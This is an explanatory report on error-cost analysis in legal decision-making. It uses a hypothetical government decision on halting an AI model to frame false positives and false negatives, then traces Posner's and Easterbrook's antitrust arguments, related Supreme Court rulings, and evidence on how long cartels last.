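# Wrongful intervention and wrongful inaction: error-cost analysis from antitrust to catastrophic AI risk

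## What are error costs, and how can a regulator be wrong in two ways?

Error-cost analysis is a method for choosing between legal rules by adding up the harm their mistakes cause. American scholars of law and economics developed it in the 1970s. Its premise is that courts and regulators act on incomplete evidence and will sometimes be wrong, whichever rule they follow. The method is best known from antitrust, the law that protects competition between firms, but the reasoning applies to any authority that must decide whether to stop something before it can be sure of the effects.

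Suppose a government must decide whether to halt a newly released AI model. A halt is an order to stop the training, release or use of a model, temporarily or permanently. Early tests suggest the model could help people carry out cyberattacks, but the developer disputes the tests, and millions of people already use the model for ordinary work. The model counts as harmful if leaving it in use would do more damage than good. There are four possible outcomes, because the government may or may not order the halt, and the model may or may not be harmful.

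| | The model is in fact harmful | The model is in fact harmless or beneficial |
|---|---|---|
| The government halts it | Right decision: the order prevents the harm | False positive: society loses the model's benefits and gains nothing |
| The government refrains | False negative: the harm goes ahead | Right decision: people keep the benefits |

Officials choose only the row, which is whether to intervene. When they decide, they don't know the column, which is whether the activity would be harmful. Sometimes they never find out, since a model that nobody runs gives little evidence of what it would have done.

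A regulator makes a false positive error, or wrongful intervention, when it stops or punishes conduct that is harmless or beneficial. It makes a false negative error, or wrongful inaction, when it leaves harmful conduct alone. Statisticians call these type I and type II errors. Error costs are the total losses to society from both. A regulator can make the second kind of error without reaching a decision, for example by never opening a file on a dangerous product.

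The labels cause confusion because some fields reverse them, and drug approval is the main case. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), a guidance document from the US drug regulator, the FDA, treats a trial as a test of the hypothesis that the drug has no effect. A type I error means rejecting that hypothesis when it is true, and so concluding that a useless drug works. The usual limit on that risk is 2.5 percent. Chaudhuri and Lo, writing on the ethics of medical approvals, accordingly call the approval of an ineffective therapy the false positive. The labels differ because a "positive" in antitrust is a finding of harm, so a false positive stops something good, whereas in a drug trial it is a finding of benefit, so a false positive lets an ineffective drug through.

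Even a single organisation can use these labels inconsistently. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Danger of Too Much Caution* calls approving a harmful product a "type I" error, while its *Tensions within the FDA* uses the term for rejecting something that officials should have accepted. This report uses the antitrust convention from here on, so rejecting a good drug is a false positive and approving a bad one is a false negative.

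### The sum to minimise

The arithmetic goes back to Richard Posner's *An Economic Approach to Legal Procedure and Judicial Administration* (1973), which proposed that the purpose of legal procedure is to minimise the sum of "error costs" and the "direct costs" of the procedure itself, such as the time of judges, lawyers and litigants. An error cost is the probability of a mistake multiplied by the damage if one occurs. On this view, spending an extra dollar on procedure to avoid 99 cents' worth of error is a waste.

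Posner illustrated this by asking whether an agency should have to hold a trial-type hearing before revoking someone's licence. One estimates how much likelier a mistake becomes without the hearing, multiplies that by the cost of a mistaken revocation, and compares the result with the cost of the hearing. The hearing is probably worth its cost if the case depends on disputed facts that a hearing is good at settling and losing the licence would be ruinous. Posner expected such inquiries to "rarely yield better than crude approximations", but thought them worth making because the usual alternative was an appeal to a gut sense of fairness.

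A year later Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, separated the two errors. They divided social loss into three main components: the loss from activities that society wants to prevent, the loss from desirable activities that the law deters by accident, and the cost of making and enforcing the rules. They were asking how precise a law should be. A detailed rule goes out of date as technology changes and is then costly to rewrite. A general standard, such as "act reasonably", stays current longer, but Manne points out in *Error Costs in Digital Markets* that it deters less effectively and costs more to administer.

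Paul Joskow and Alvin Klevorick brought the method into antitrust in 1979, in an article on predatory pricing, the practice of selling below cost to drive out rivals and then raising prices. The method suits this problem well because competition is also supposed to produce low prices, so a judge looking at a price cut has to predict whether it will lead to monopoly later. Manne quotes Joskow and Klevorick's instruction to choose the policy with the lowest sum of expected error costs and implementation costs in the market under study. They also warned that a rule designed for one market might not suit another.

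Easterbrook (1984), in *The Limits of Antitrust*, extended the approach to the whole of antitrust. His version of the objective has become the standard one, and in the terms used here it reads:

Total cost of a rule = cost of false positives + cost of false negatives + cost of running the system

There is a minor dispute over who deserves credit for error-cost analysis. Baker, in *Taking the Error Out of "Error Cost" Analysis*, objects that Easterbrook's admirers overlook Joskow and Klevorick. Manne replies that Easterbrook cited them himself, and that earlier writers had applied the idea only to particular areas of antitrust. Both are right about the record. Easterbrook says in a footnote that he borrowed the approach and generalised it. He also argued for leaning toward inaction when in doubt, but the method can be used without accepting that argument. Baker rejects the argument and still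 describes the underlying decision theory as a neutral tool.

*The Error Cost Approach to Section 2 Legal Standards* (Hylton, 2009) gives an example in which a court can apply standard A or standard B. Under A, the probability of a false negative is 1/4 and that of a false positive is 1/5. Under B, these probabilities are reversed. A false negative costs $1 and a false positive costs $2.

- Standard A: (1/4 × $1) + (1/5 × $2) = $0.65
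- Standard B: (1/5 × $1) + (1/4 × $2) = $0.70

Standard A comes out five cents ahead, although the two standards make mistakes equally often, because a false positive is assumed to cost twice as much as a false negative. If the two costs were swapped, so that a false negative cost $2, B would come out ahead by the same five cents. Hylton's example also leaves out the third term. If trials under A cost ten cents more per case than trials under B, then B is the better rule even with the original error costs. Easterbrook remarked about that third term that "We do not hold three-week trials about parking tickets", and some harmful conduct is too trivial to be worth the expense of catching.

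An obvious weakness of error-cost analysis is that someone has to supply the numbers. Manne distinguishes risk, where decision-makers know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, from uncertainty, where they know only the outcomes, and ignorance, where they know neither. He classes most antitrust decisions as made in ignorance, particularly those about new business practices. A calculation based on guesses cannot be more reliable than the guesses, but it can still be useful because it forces people to state which guess the conclusion depends on.

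### Everyone who lives under the rule

Counting the wrong verdicts in court files misses the harm a rule does by deterring beneficial or legal behavior. Baker illustrates this with a draconian penalty for parking in front of a fire hydrant. Nobody parks there, so no cases reach court, no judge convicts or acquits anyone by mistake, and nobody spends money on litigation. The rule looks perfect in the court files. Yet a doctor rushing to save a life will drive past the only free space on the street, although the benefit of stopping there would far outweigh the small risk of a fire in the next ten minutes. Other drivers will avoid legal spaces near the hydrant, for fear that an aggressive warden will ticket them and a court will uphold the ticket.

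The opposite policy, never enforcing the rule, gets the same perfect score. There are again no cases and so no judicial errors, even though cars block the hydrants.

The doctor and the cautious drivers are examples of chilling, which occurs when people or firms give up beneficial conduct because they fear that the authorities will wrongly stop or punish it. Court files do not record this loss or the harm that people do because they expect the authorities not to act, but both count as error costs. Chilling spreads widely in antitrust because a ruling against one firm sets a precedent for every other firm that uses the same practice, sometimes in unrelated industries. Halting one AI model would likewise influence what other developers decide to build or release.

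Baker warns that false positives do not always produce too much deterrence, nor false negatives too little, and Posner's 1973 article explains why. Deterrence depends on the difference between the punishment a person can expect if he offends and the punishment he can expect if he does not. Suppose the fine is $1,000 and courts impose it on 60 percent of offenders and 10 percent of innocent people. The expected fine is $600 for offending and $100 for behaving well, so the incentive to behave well is worth $500. If the courts accept weaker evidence and fine 70 percent of offenders but also 40 percent of innocent people, the incentive drops to $300. The courts then catch more of the guilty but deter less, because people who behave well are now much more likely to be fined anyway.

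The two errors also do not cancel out. Posner considers a company that can buy equipment to prevent accidents. If courts hold it liable for only 80 percent of the accidents it causes, it will value each dollar of prevented damage at 80 cents and buy too little equipment. If courts also make it pay for some accidents it did not cause, its total payments may match the damage it causes, but its incentives will stay mostly the same, because better equipment would not have prevented an accident that somebody else caused or that the claimant invented. Posner allows exceptions, such as a victim who exaggerates a real injury. He concludes that errors in both directions will, on balance, still leave the company too careless.

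### Burden and standard of proof

Legislators and judges can trade wrongful interventions for wrongful inaction, or the reverse, by setting the burden and standard of proof, though they cannot simply order fewer mistakes. The burden of proof determines who must persuade, and therefore who loses if the evidence is inconclusive, while the standard determines how convincing the evidence must be.

Suppose the tests of the AI model are ambiguous. With the same evidence, the model stays in use if the government bears the burden of proof and comes down if the developer bears it. American drug law places the burden on the manufacturer, which must supply substantial evidence that a drug works before the FDA will approve it. Ordinary civil courts place it on the plaintiff, the party asking for action. Posner's economic explanation is that shifting a loss from one party to another costs money and achieves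 nothing if nobody can tell who was responsible. He also notes that courts sometimes require the defendant to produce evidence because the defendant can do so more cheaply, as when a patient was unconscious during an operation and would struggle to say what went wrong.

The standard of proof depends on the type of case. Civil courts generally ask whether the plaintiff's account is more likely true than not, which treats a dollar wrongly taken from a defendant as equal to a dollar wrongly denied to a plaintiff. Criminal courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and so accept many wrongful acquittals to avoid a few wrongful convictions. Posner guessed that perhaps five percent of mistaken criminal verdicts convict an innocent person.

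Posner's most instructive example takes the trade-off between the two errors to its extreme. Suppose courts in accident cases are right 90 percent of the time. They excuse 10 percent of the injurers who ought to pay, and they compensate 10 percent of the victims who ought to bear their own loss because they could have avoided the accident more cheaply. Then the law changes, and a defendant must prove to a certainty that he is not liable. Victims now win every case, so the first error falls from 10 percent to zero and the second rises from 10 percent to 100. The same happens in the other direction, since courts can guarantee that they never convict an innocent person only by convicting nobody. Posner thought the extremes were probably worse than the middle, but that nobody could judge a moderate tilt without real figures for the costs on each side.

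Better evidence can reduce both kinds of error at once, but it costs more. A Cato Institute article on Easterbrook's work compares the problem to whack-a-mole, since a stricter test for liability lets more harmful conduct through, a looser test catches more harmless conduct, and a subtler test that separates the two more accurately costs more to apply.

Kaplow (2011), in *Burden of Proof*, argues that if the aim is to maximise social welfare, how convincing the evidence must be should depend on how much harm the standard deters and how much good conduct it chills. Those quantities have almost nothing to do with the "more likely than not" test, which rests on the more intuitive criterion of how likely it is that this particular defendant did wrong. This generalises the lesson of the hydrant, that a verdict can be the best available reading of the evidence in one case and still belong to a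 rule that makes everybody else behave worse.

### What antitrust law forbids

The central US antitrust statute is the Sherman Act of 1890. Its first section outlaws agreements "in restraint of trade", such as a pact between rivals to fix prices. Its second makes it illegal to monopolise a market or attempt to, which in practice means winning or keeping a monopoly by shutting rivals out rather than by serving customers better. The Clayton Act adds a ban on mergers that may substantially lessen competition. As another Cato Institute article notes, the Sherman Act defines neither "restraint of trade" nor "monopolize", so judges had to work out which business practices count.

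## Why did Easterbrook want antitrust to err toward inaction?

The judges settled on two methods. Under a per se rule, a court condemns a whole category of conduct without asking what effect it had in the case at hand. Under the rule of reason, the court examines the particular practice and decides whether it promoted or suppressed competition. In the early 1970s the per se category was large. It covered price-fixing between rivals, tying (supplying one product only to customers who also take another), resale price maintenance (a manufacturer setting the price its retailers must charge), and agreements that gave each dealer its own territory.

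Easterbrook, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, delivered "The Limits of Antitrust" as a lecture in April 1984. By then the Supreme Court had moved several practices out of the per se category, and he thought the rule of reason was a poor replacement. The Court had told judges to consider the history of a practice, its purpose, the state of the industry before and after, and much else, without telling them how to weigh these factors. "When everything is relevant, nothing is dispositive," he wrote. He doubted that even twelve economists with all the data and an unlimited computer budget would agree on whether a given practice helped consumers.

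Priest (2010), in *The Limits Of Antitrust And The Chicago School Tradition*, traces Easterbrook's pessimism about judges to his Chicago predecessors Aaron Director and Ronald Coase, who expected courts to make mistakes and trusted markets more than governments to deal with monopoly.

### Why judges condemn what they don't understand

Firms try dozens of practices and keep the few that work, often without knowing why they work. A successful practice takes customers from rivals, who can sue at once, whereas economists may need years to explain what the practice achieves. So the judge sees a damaged competitor and a defendant with no good explanation. Banning the practice looks safe to the judge, since the ban might prevent harm and the defendant hasn't shown that it needs the practice.

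Easterbrook called this attitude the "inhospitality tradition", a term he took from the antitrust scholar Donald Turner. He also quoted Coase's complaint that an economist who doesn't understand a business practice "looks for a monopoly explanation". The judge's reasoning goes wrong because a firm can benefit from a practice, and pass the benefit on to customers, without being able to prove the benefit in court.

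### Three reasons to lean toward inaction

Any simple rule will sometimes give the wrong answer. Easterbrook argued that "errors on the side of excusing questionable practices are preferable" and gave three reasons.

Easterbrook began by claiming that most cooperation between firms is beneficial. A firm consists of people cooperating who could have competed with one another, and every partnership, joint venture and contract also involves cooperation. If most practices in a category are useful, a court that knows little about a particular one does best to leave it alone. Economists can construct models in which a normally useful practice does harm, but Easterbrook dismissed these as "existence theorems". He argued that searching for real examples would be expensive and would deter useful conduct.

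Easterbrook did not measure the base rate, the share of practices that are harmful. Wright and Mungan (2021), in *The Easterbrook Theorem*, try to fill this gap for vertical arrangements, those between firms at different stages of supply, such as a manufacturer and a shop. They read the economic literature as showing that harmful vertical arrangements are "exceedingly rare". They acknowledge Baker's objection that harmful arrangements may be rare because the law deters them, and answer that economists have looked hard for harm and found little.

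Easterbrook's best-known reason is that "the economic system corrects monopoly more readily than it corrects judicial errors". A monopolist's high prices attract rivals, whose entry brings prices down. No comparable process removes a mistaken Supreme Court ruling, which lower courts must follow. If the ruling bans a useful practice, companies that would face more competition without the ban have a reason to defend it. And a company sued over the practice will usually deny having used it instead of explaining why it is useful, so judges rarely hear the argument that might change their minds.

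Easterbrook claimed that judges are slower than markets. He conceded that markets may be slow too ("True, this long run may be a long time coming") and that society loses in the meantime, and he described the central purpose of antitrust as speeding up the arrival of that long run.

The argument therefore depends on how long each kind of error lasts, and the duration of legal errors varies a good deal. Easterbrook mentions in his footnotes one doctrine that the Supreme Court overruled after ten years and another that it overruled after 37. Suppose a wrongful ban costs $1 million a year and lasts 37 years, while a wrongly tolerated monopoly costs $3 million a year. If rivals erode the monopoly in five years, it costs $15 million in total, compared with $37 million for the ban. If they take 20 years, the monopoly costs $60 million, and tolerating it is the worse mistake.

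Finally, Easterbrook argued that wrongly condemning an efficient practice often costs society more than wrongly tolerating a monopoly. A practice that lowers production costs saves money on every unit. Economists usually count a monopoly's cost to society as only the loss on units that buyers give up because of the higher price.

In a hypothetical example, a firm sells 100 units at $10 each, which is also what each one costs to make. It then gains some monopoly power, raises the price to $11 and sells 90. The buyers of those 90 units pay $90 more in total, which economists treat as a transfer to the firm, not a loss to society. The loss comes from the ten units that are no longer sold. Their buyers valued them at between $10 and $11, on average about 50 cents more than they cost to make, so society loses about $5. If the practice that gave the firm its monopoly power also cut the cost of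 making each of the remaining 90 units by ten cents, it would save $9 and leave society better off despite the 10 percent price rise.

The sum changes if only consumers count, because they have lost $95. Easterbrook also admitted in a footnote that firms spend money to win and keep monopoly profits. If this firm spent all $90 on lobbying and obstructing its rivals, society would also lose $95. He called such spending very hard to measure and set it aside, though $90 of it would more than reverse the result in this example.

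### The tying example

Easterbrook used tying to show what a low base rate does to the record of a fairly accurate court. Suppose 5 percent of tying arrangements are harmful and courts decide 10 percent of cases wrongly. He observed that the courts would then condemn about twice as many beneficial arrangements as harmful ones. For 1,000 arrangements the figures are:

| | Harmful | Harmless or beneficial | Total |
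|---|---|---|---|
| Courts condemn | 45 | 95 (false positives) | 140 |
| Courts allow | 5 (false negatives) | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The courts are right nine times out of ten, yet about two thirds of the arrangements they condemn are harmless. Harmless arrangements outnumber harmful ones by 19 to one, so the same error rate produces many more mistakes among them.

This example shows how many errors courts make, but not how much harm each error does. Compared with a policy of never condemning a tie, the courts in the table stop 45 harmful ties and 95 harmless ones. That is an improvement only if a harmful tie does more than about 2.1 times as much harm as the loss of a harmless one (95 divided by 45). Some of the 95 may also be neutral, and stopping a neutral practice does little harm beyond the cost of litigation. The example therefore supports inaction only when combined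 with Easterbrook's claim that the cost of monopoly is small.

The example also treats the cases in court as a random sample of all ties. If plaintiffs are more likely to sue over harmful ties, the base rate of harm will be higher in court than in the economy. At a base rate of 10 percent, the courts would condemn 90 harmful ties and 90 harmless ones.

Easterbrook cited the reversal rate in federal appeals courts, 17.3 percent of civil antitrust cases in 1983, as evidence that courts err often. This is weak support for any particular error rate because losing parties tend to appeal the closer cases, and the figure does not separate wrongful condemnations from wrongful acquittals.

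Easterbrook returned to the arithmetic in a 2003 speech, which Wright quotes in *Easterbrook on False Positives* (2007). Large firms often face several suits over one practice. If ten courts decide independently and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly condemning the practice, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Easterbrook pointed out that a single judge's injunction could then end the practice nationwide. Even with a 5 percent error rate per case, the risk over ten suits is about 40 percent. Courts see much of the same evidence and read one another's opinions, so their errors are not independent and the actual risk is lower, but it still grows with the number of suits.

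Supporters of more enforcement sometimes ask for an actual case in which a court wrongly convicted a monopolist. Wright (2009), in *More on Error Costs*, calls this a misunderstanding, because the main harm comes from firms avoiding beneficial practices for fear of liability, and court verdicts don't show that. But this also makes his side's claim hard to verify, since nobody can observe the practices that firms decided against.

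### Five filters

Easterbrook wanted courts to apply a series of cheap tests, which he called filters, before attempting a full inquiry under the rule of reason. Most cases would end at one of the filters, without a long trial over the challenged practice's effects. He did not propose to legalise every practice that is usually harmless.

The plaintiff would begin by showing that the defendants have market power, the ability to raise prices significantly without losing so many sales that the increase is unprofitable. Firms without it can't hurt competition, because their customers will go elsewhere. Easterbrook's examples include a group of small grocers who created a shared brand called Topco and limited the territories in which each could sell it. They had a small share of a fiercely competitive business, and the limits applied only to that brand, yet the Supreme Court condemned the agreement.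 Another firm, which supplied less than 1 percent of the nation's credit, spent more than a decade in litigation before the Court decided that it lacked market power. Easterbrook thought this was obvious the day the plaintiff filed.

Next, the plaintiff would have to show that the practice could make the defendant richer by harming consumers. If it could not, either the defendant would lose money and stop, or the practice was efficient. Easterbrook applied this to a pending lawsuit in which American television makers accused Japanese competitors of selling below cost for at least 15 years to drive them out of business. To recover their losses, he reasoned, the Japanese firms would have to keep a cartel together for at least 30 years. Each member would be tempted to undercut the others, and manufacturers in Korea and elsewhere could enter the market. He found it more plausible that the Japanese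 firms had never sold below cost and were just competing hard.

If a case passed both filters, the court would ask whether the agreement was "naked", meaning that the firms had agreed on something like price without combining any of their operations. The court would condemn a naked agreement at once. If the practice had potential benefits, the court would apply three more filters.

One of Easterbrook's filters was whether all the manufacturers in an industry used the same practice. If some tie their products or restrict their dealers and others do not, customers have a choice, and a newcomer can find distributors willing to work with it. Easterbrook would have dismissed such a case without further inquiry. He thought this filter would dispose of almost all challenges to vertical practices.

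The court would then look at output and survival. If a firm's sales rose after it adopted the practice, and nothing else explained the rise, its customers probably gained. If the figures were too old to find, the court could ask whether the practice had lasted. Easterbrook suggested dismissing a case if the firm had used the practice for five years without losing much market share. He admitted that five years was arbitrary and said the period should depend on how hard it was to enter the business. But the survival test depends on markets correcting themselves, which his critics dispute. A practice that kept rivals out would also last five years without the firm losing market share, and the court would count that as evidence of benefit.

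The last filter concerns who is suing. Low prices help consumers but hurt rivals, so Easterbrook wanted courts to treat suits by rivals with the "utmost suspicion". When General Motors and Toyota agreed to build small cars together in California, Chrysler sued. Easterbrook argued that if the venture were a scheme to raise car prices, Chrysler would have profited by raising its own, so the lawsuit was a sign that Chrysler expected prices to fall. This inference is persuasive for such a joint venture, but less so when a dominant firm cuts off a rival's supplies or customers, because the conduct that hurts the rival will also raise prices later.

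### Why naked cartels stay illegal

The same method led Easterbrook to accept a flat ban on naked cartels, which he wrote "reduce output and produce nothing in return". Nearly all of them are harmful, so a ban produces few false positives, and each one does little harm because the banned cartel offered hardly any efficiency. He cited a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, which found that enforcing the ban had lowered prices for electrical equipment by 4 to 10 percent. He would have narrowed the existing ban slightly, because he would still have required plaintiffs to show market power and a profit motive first.

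Easterbrook's case for inaction requires a real prospect that the court will destroy something valuable, as well as a market that corrects itself. He believed that cartels rarely last five years, so if quick self-correction were enough, courts should leave them alone too. He wanted them banned anyway, because a ban sacrifices almost nothing of value and gives consumers several years of lower prices.

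### What the Supreme Court did with the argument

In *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986), two American manufacturers claimed that 21 Japanese firms had used high prices at home to pay for below-cost television sales in the United States. The Supreme Court sided with the Japanese firms and, as Manne notes, cited Easterbrook's article to show that failed predatory pricing is costly to the firms that try it. It warned that mistaken inferences in such cases "chill the very conduct the antitrust laws are designed to protect", which here meant price cuts. After the ruling, a plaintiff whose theory made no economic sense needed stronger evidence than usual to get to trial.

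In *Brooke Group* (1993) the Court made predatory pricing harder to prove. A plaintiff must show that the defendant priced below cost and had a realistic prospect of recovering its losses later. This test closely resembles Easterbrook's profit filter. *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) concerned a monopolist's duty to deal with its competitors in an industry that Congress had already regulated. The Court refused to extend that duty and wrote that "the cost of false positives counsels against an undue expansion" of liability for monopolisation.

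In *Leegin* (2007) the Court overturned its 1911 per se ban on minimum resale price maintenance and moved the practice to the rule of reason, citing another of Easterbrook's articles. The mistake had lasted 96 years, which is good evidence for his claim that legal errors persist, and Wright and Mungan use it that way.

The Court also applied the reasoning to procedure. Most of the cost of an antitrust suit comes from discovery, the exchange of documents and testimony before trial, and a defendant may settle a weak claim to avoid that cost. In *Twombly* (2007) the Court therefore required plaintiffs to set out a plausible case in the complaint. Wright and Mungan count at least fourteen justices who voted for decisions that treat false positives as the worse error in antitrust.

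These decisions show that the argument was influential, but they are weaker evidence that it is correct, since the Court relied mostly on economic theory and did not measure how often courts err or how long monopolies last. Academics disagreed from the start. Markovits (1984) replied to Easterbrook in the same volume of the *Texas Law Review* with *The Limits to Simplifying Antitrust*. Devlin and Jacobs (2010), in *Antitrust Error*, challenge what they regard as a bias toward underenforcement, and Hovenkamp, in *Antitrust Error Costs*, says Easterbrook rationalised such a bias. The law professor Thomas Lambert accepts the goal of minimising error and decision costs but calls it "questionable" that false convictions are systematically worse.

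The Court's decisions also create a problem for the argument. Wright and Mungan defend Easterbrook partly by saying that a false positive spreads through precedent while a false negative usually stays with one firm, because later plaintiffs can still sue other firms over similar conduct. That is true of a single verdict, but not of a Supreme Court rule that makes a whole class of suits harder to win. If *Brooke Group* or *Trinko* was a mistake, it has allowed harmful conduct across industries for decades, and a new competitor entering one market does not change the rule. Wright and Mungan find it ironic that critics complain that markets correct themselves slowly while also complaining that the law has failed to correct these decisions. But critics can hold both views, since legal error may persist in either direction.

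### New products and practices

Manne and Wright (2009), in *The Limits of Antitrust in the New Economy*, argue that the case for restraint is strongest where firms innovate. They describe a recurring pattern in which a firm introduces an unfamiliar product or business practice, economists explain it as a monopoly tactic, and courts react with hostility, but later research usually finds that the practice has benefits. Manne and Wright attribute this partly to economists' incentives, since publishing models of market failure can advance their careers. Firms, meanwhile, develop their practices by trial and error and struggle to give a court a justification it recognises.

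If they are right, innovation makes false positives more likely. It also makes them more harmful, because a ruling against one new practice may discourage others. Many lawyers had thought error-cost analysis favoured the rule of reason, since a court that studies each case should make fewer mistakes than one that bans whole categories. Manne and Wright agree that per se bans are unsuitable for innovations, but they also don't want generalist judges to evaluate the latest economic theory case by case. They prefer simple filters like Easterbrook's and propose five of their own.

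The history is suggestive, but the examples are practices that economists later defended, which makes early suspicion look worse than it might in a full sample. Innovation can also make a false negative more harmful. If a dominant firm shuts out a rival with a better product, consumers lose that product and pay more for the old one.

Manne also defends the presumption against intervention by arguing that the lack of evidence is itself a reason for restraint. He concedes that evidence for the presumption is hard to find, but says that evidence against it is equally unavailable. Lack of evidence alone can't justify restraint, because a court that knows nothing about a practice's effects doesn't know that tolerating it does little harm. The court also needs some belief about how common, lasting or large the harms are.

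### Using the standard of proof

Easterbrook wanted to change the rules on what conduct is illegal, whereas Wright and Mungan propose to keep those rules but require stronger evidence that a firm has broken them. In their model, the evidence in each case has a score between 0 and 1, which tends to be higher for harmful conduct than for harmless conduct. The court condemns the defendant if the score is above a cut-off. Raising the cut-off reduces α, the probability that the court condemns a harmless defendant, and increases β, the probability that it clears a harmful one.

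Expected error cost = (α × share of harmless defendants × cost of a false positive) + (β × share of harmful defendants × cost of a false negative)

The court should raise the cut-off until the saving from fewer false positives just equals the added cost of false negatives. At the best cut-off, the evidence satisfies this condition:

Likelihood of the evidence if the conduct is harmful ÷ likelihood if it is harmless = (share harmless × cost of a false positive) ÷ (share harmful × cost of a false negative)

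Suppose 60 percent of defendants are harmless and a false positive costs twice as much as a false negative. The right-hand side is (0.6 × 2) ÷ (0.4 × 1) = 3, so the court should condemn only on evidence at least three times as likely to come from harmful as from harmless conduct.

The ordinary civil standard, "more likely than not", is less strict. On one reading, the evidence only has to be more likely to come from a harmful defendant than from a harmless one, so the required ratio is 1. On another, the court also considers what share of defendants are harmless, and the required ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. Neither reading considers the costs of the two errors. Wright and Mungan prove that the best standard is stricter than both if at least half of defendants are harmless and a false positive costs more than a false negative. They call this result the Easterbrook theorem.

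Wright and Mungan assume that false positives cost more than false negatives. The theorem does not prove this, and they say it is very difficult to test. If a false negative cost twice as much as a false positive in the example above, the required ratio would drop to (0.6 × 1) ÷ (0.4 × 2) = 0.75, and the court should accept weaker evidence than either reading of the civil standard requires.

The model also assumes fixed numbers of harmful and harmless defendants, so it leaves out chilling and deterrence. An earlier paper by the same two scholars, which Manne quotes, covers those effects. It too favours a standard of proof stricter than "more likely than not", again on the assumption that beneficial conduct does more good than harmful conduct does damage.

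### The four premises

Easterbrook's argument for erring toward inaction depends on four factual premises. Any of them could be false even if the others are true, and a premise that is true of tying may be false of mergers or of something outside antitrust.

1. Low base rate: harmful conduct is a small share of the conduct that a rule would stop. Naked cartels are Easterbrook's own example of a category where this is false.
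2. Self-correction of tolerated harm: if the law wrongly allows something, competitors or customers will shrink the damage within a reasonable time. Monopolies that last for decades would count against this premise, and so would harms that nobody can profit from ending.
3. Persistence of legal error: a wrongful prohibition outlasts the harm that a wrongful permission would have caused. The premise is weaker where a ban expires by itself or officials can easily reverse it, and where wrongful permissions are just as hard to undo.
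4. Small loss per missed case: a harmful practice that escapes costs society less than the loss of a beneficial one. A few very large harms could outweigh many small benefits, even if the base rate were low.

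## Do markets correct false negatives even in antitrust?

Easterbrook relied mainly on theory to defend two of these premises, that markets correct themselves and that legal errors persist. Later scholars have compared both premises with the record of monopolies, cartels and court rulings.

Baker, who has written the most detailed critique, accepts that easy entry corrects high prices and adds that the threat of entry alone may prevent them. But he thinks Easterbrook's followers also assume, usually without saying so, that entry works often, fully and quickly enough in the concentrated markets where antitrust cases arise that false positives do more harm overall than false negatives. He finds little evidence for that assumption.

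### When competitors stay out

A newcomer cares less about today's price than about the price after it enters. Suppose a monopolist makes a product for $8 and sells it for $12, and a newcomer could make it for $9. If the monopolist would respond to entry by cutting its price to $8.50, the newcomer would lose 50 cents on every unit. Expecting this, it stays out, and customers keep paying $12. Baker cites several economists on this point, including Joseph Stiglitz, who argued that even small sunk costs (money a firm can't recover if it leaves the market) may deter entry.

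Airlines once seemed to be the best example of a market with easy entry. An airline can move a plane to any route where fares are high, so some economists argued around 1980 that even a route with one carrier would have competitive fares. By 1986 William Baumol and Robert Willig, who had helped develop the theory, conceded that airlines did not fit it well.

A dominant firm can also keep rivals out deliberately, and Baker's main example is Microsoft. In the 1990s people bought Windows because most programs ran on it, and developers wrote programs for Windows because most people had it, so even a better operating system would have had few programs to offer. Netscape's web browser and the programming language Java threatened this advantage because developers could use them to write programs that ran on any operating system. Microsoft obstructed both, partly through exclusive deals that closed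 off the best ways to distribute a rival browser. In 2001 a federal appeals court held that Microsoft had illegally maintained its monopoly. Robert Bork, a leading Chicago critic of antitrust who usually doubted such claims, agreed that Microsoft had harmed competition, although he was representing Netscape at the time.

Waiting for the market to correct that monopoly would have made little sense, because Microsoft was attacking the products most likely to correct it. Baker gives older and newer examples of the same conduct. An Ohio newspaper, the *Lorain Journal*, tried to keep a radio station from competing for its advertisers, and Visa and MasterCard barred their member banks from issuing rival cards with new features.

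Some drug companies have settled lawsuits over their patents by paying competitors to delay the launch of cheaper generic copies. The FTC counted 28 possible deals of this kind in the year to September 2011 and estimated that the practice cost consumers about $3.5 billion a year.

These cases prove that self-correction can fail. Estimating how often it fails requires a larger set of cases with known start and end dates, and the best available data are on cartels.

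### How long cartels last

In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, Levenstein and Suslow (2010) studied 81 international cartels that authorities in the United States or the European Union had convicted since 1990. Most made industrial goods, and 40 percent were in chemicals. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of seven. Baker, citing the published version, adds that 28 percent lasted at least a decade and 10 percent lasted 17 years or more. Easterbrook had written, without citing evidence, that cartels rarely last five years.

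Antitrust enforcement ended almost 80 percent of these cartels. About one in six broke up before the authorities acted, because members cheated on the agreement or because producers outside it grew too large. Levenstein and Suslow give the average life for several causes of death:

| What ended the cartel | Average life in years |
|---|---|
| A member confessed in return for amnesty | 10.3 |
| Authorities found it while investigating another cartel | 8.8 |
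| Authorities investigated for other reasons, such as a whistleblower | 8.2 |
| Members cheated | 7.7 |
| Outside producers grew | 6.4 |

The last two rows are the closest measure in the data of how quickly markets correct themselves. Even when market forces ended a cartel, they took between six and eight years on average. The correction could also be abrupt. Chinese producers raised their share of the world vitamin B6 market from 3 percent in 1991 to 48 percent in 1993, and the cartel gave up in 1994.

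Thirty-six percent of the cartels took steps to exclude newcomers, for example by refusing to license technology, buying up entrants or starting price wars against them. A European cartel in insulated heating pipes spent years trying to drive out the Swedish firm Powerpipe, which eventually complained to the European Commission.

The 80 percent figure can overstate the importance of enforcement. Under an amnesty programme, the first member to confess escapes punishment, so firms have a reason to report a cartel that is no longer profitable. The French company Rhône-Poulenc belonged to a cartel in methionine, an animal feed additive, and another in methylglucamine, a chemical used in medical imaging. It confessed to the first and kept quiet about the second. The two members of the methylglucamine cartel controlled the whole world market. In methionine, Monsanto had entered the market and refused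 to join the cartel, and competition had removed most of the cartel's effect on prices before enforcement formally ended it.

Studies that include only the cartels authorities catch may also overstate how long cartels last. Levenstein and Suslow acknowledge that very short-lived cartels may form and collapse unnoticed, which would make their average too high. Suppose that out of 100 cartels, 90 last one year and ten last ten years, and that authorities have a 10 percent chance of catching any active cartel in a given year. They would catch about nine of the short cartels and between six and seven of the long ones, so long cartels would make up about 40 percent of the sample but only 10 percent of the total.

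Tougher enforcement may temporarily add to the bias. Joseph Harrington and Myong-Hun Chang, whose model Levenstein and Suslow discuss, predict that it will make the weakest cartels collapse immediately, leaving older and more stable ones for the authorities to find.

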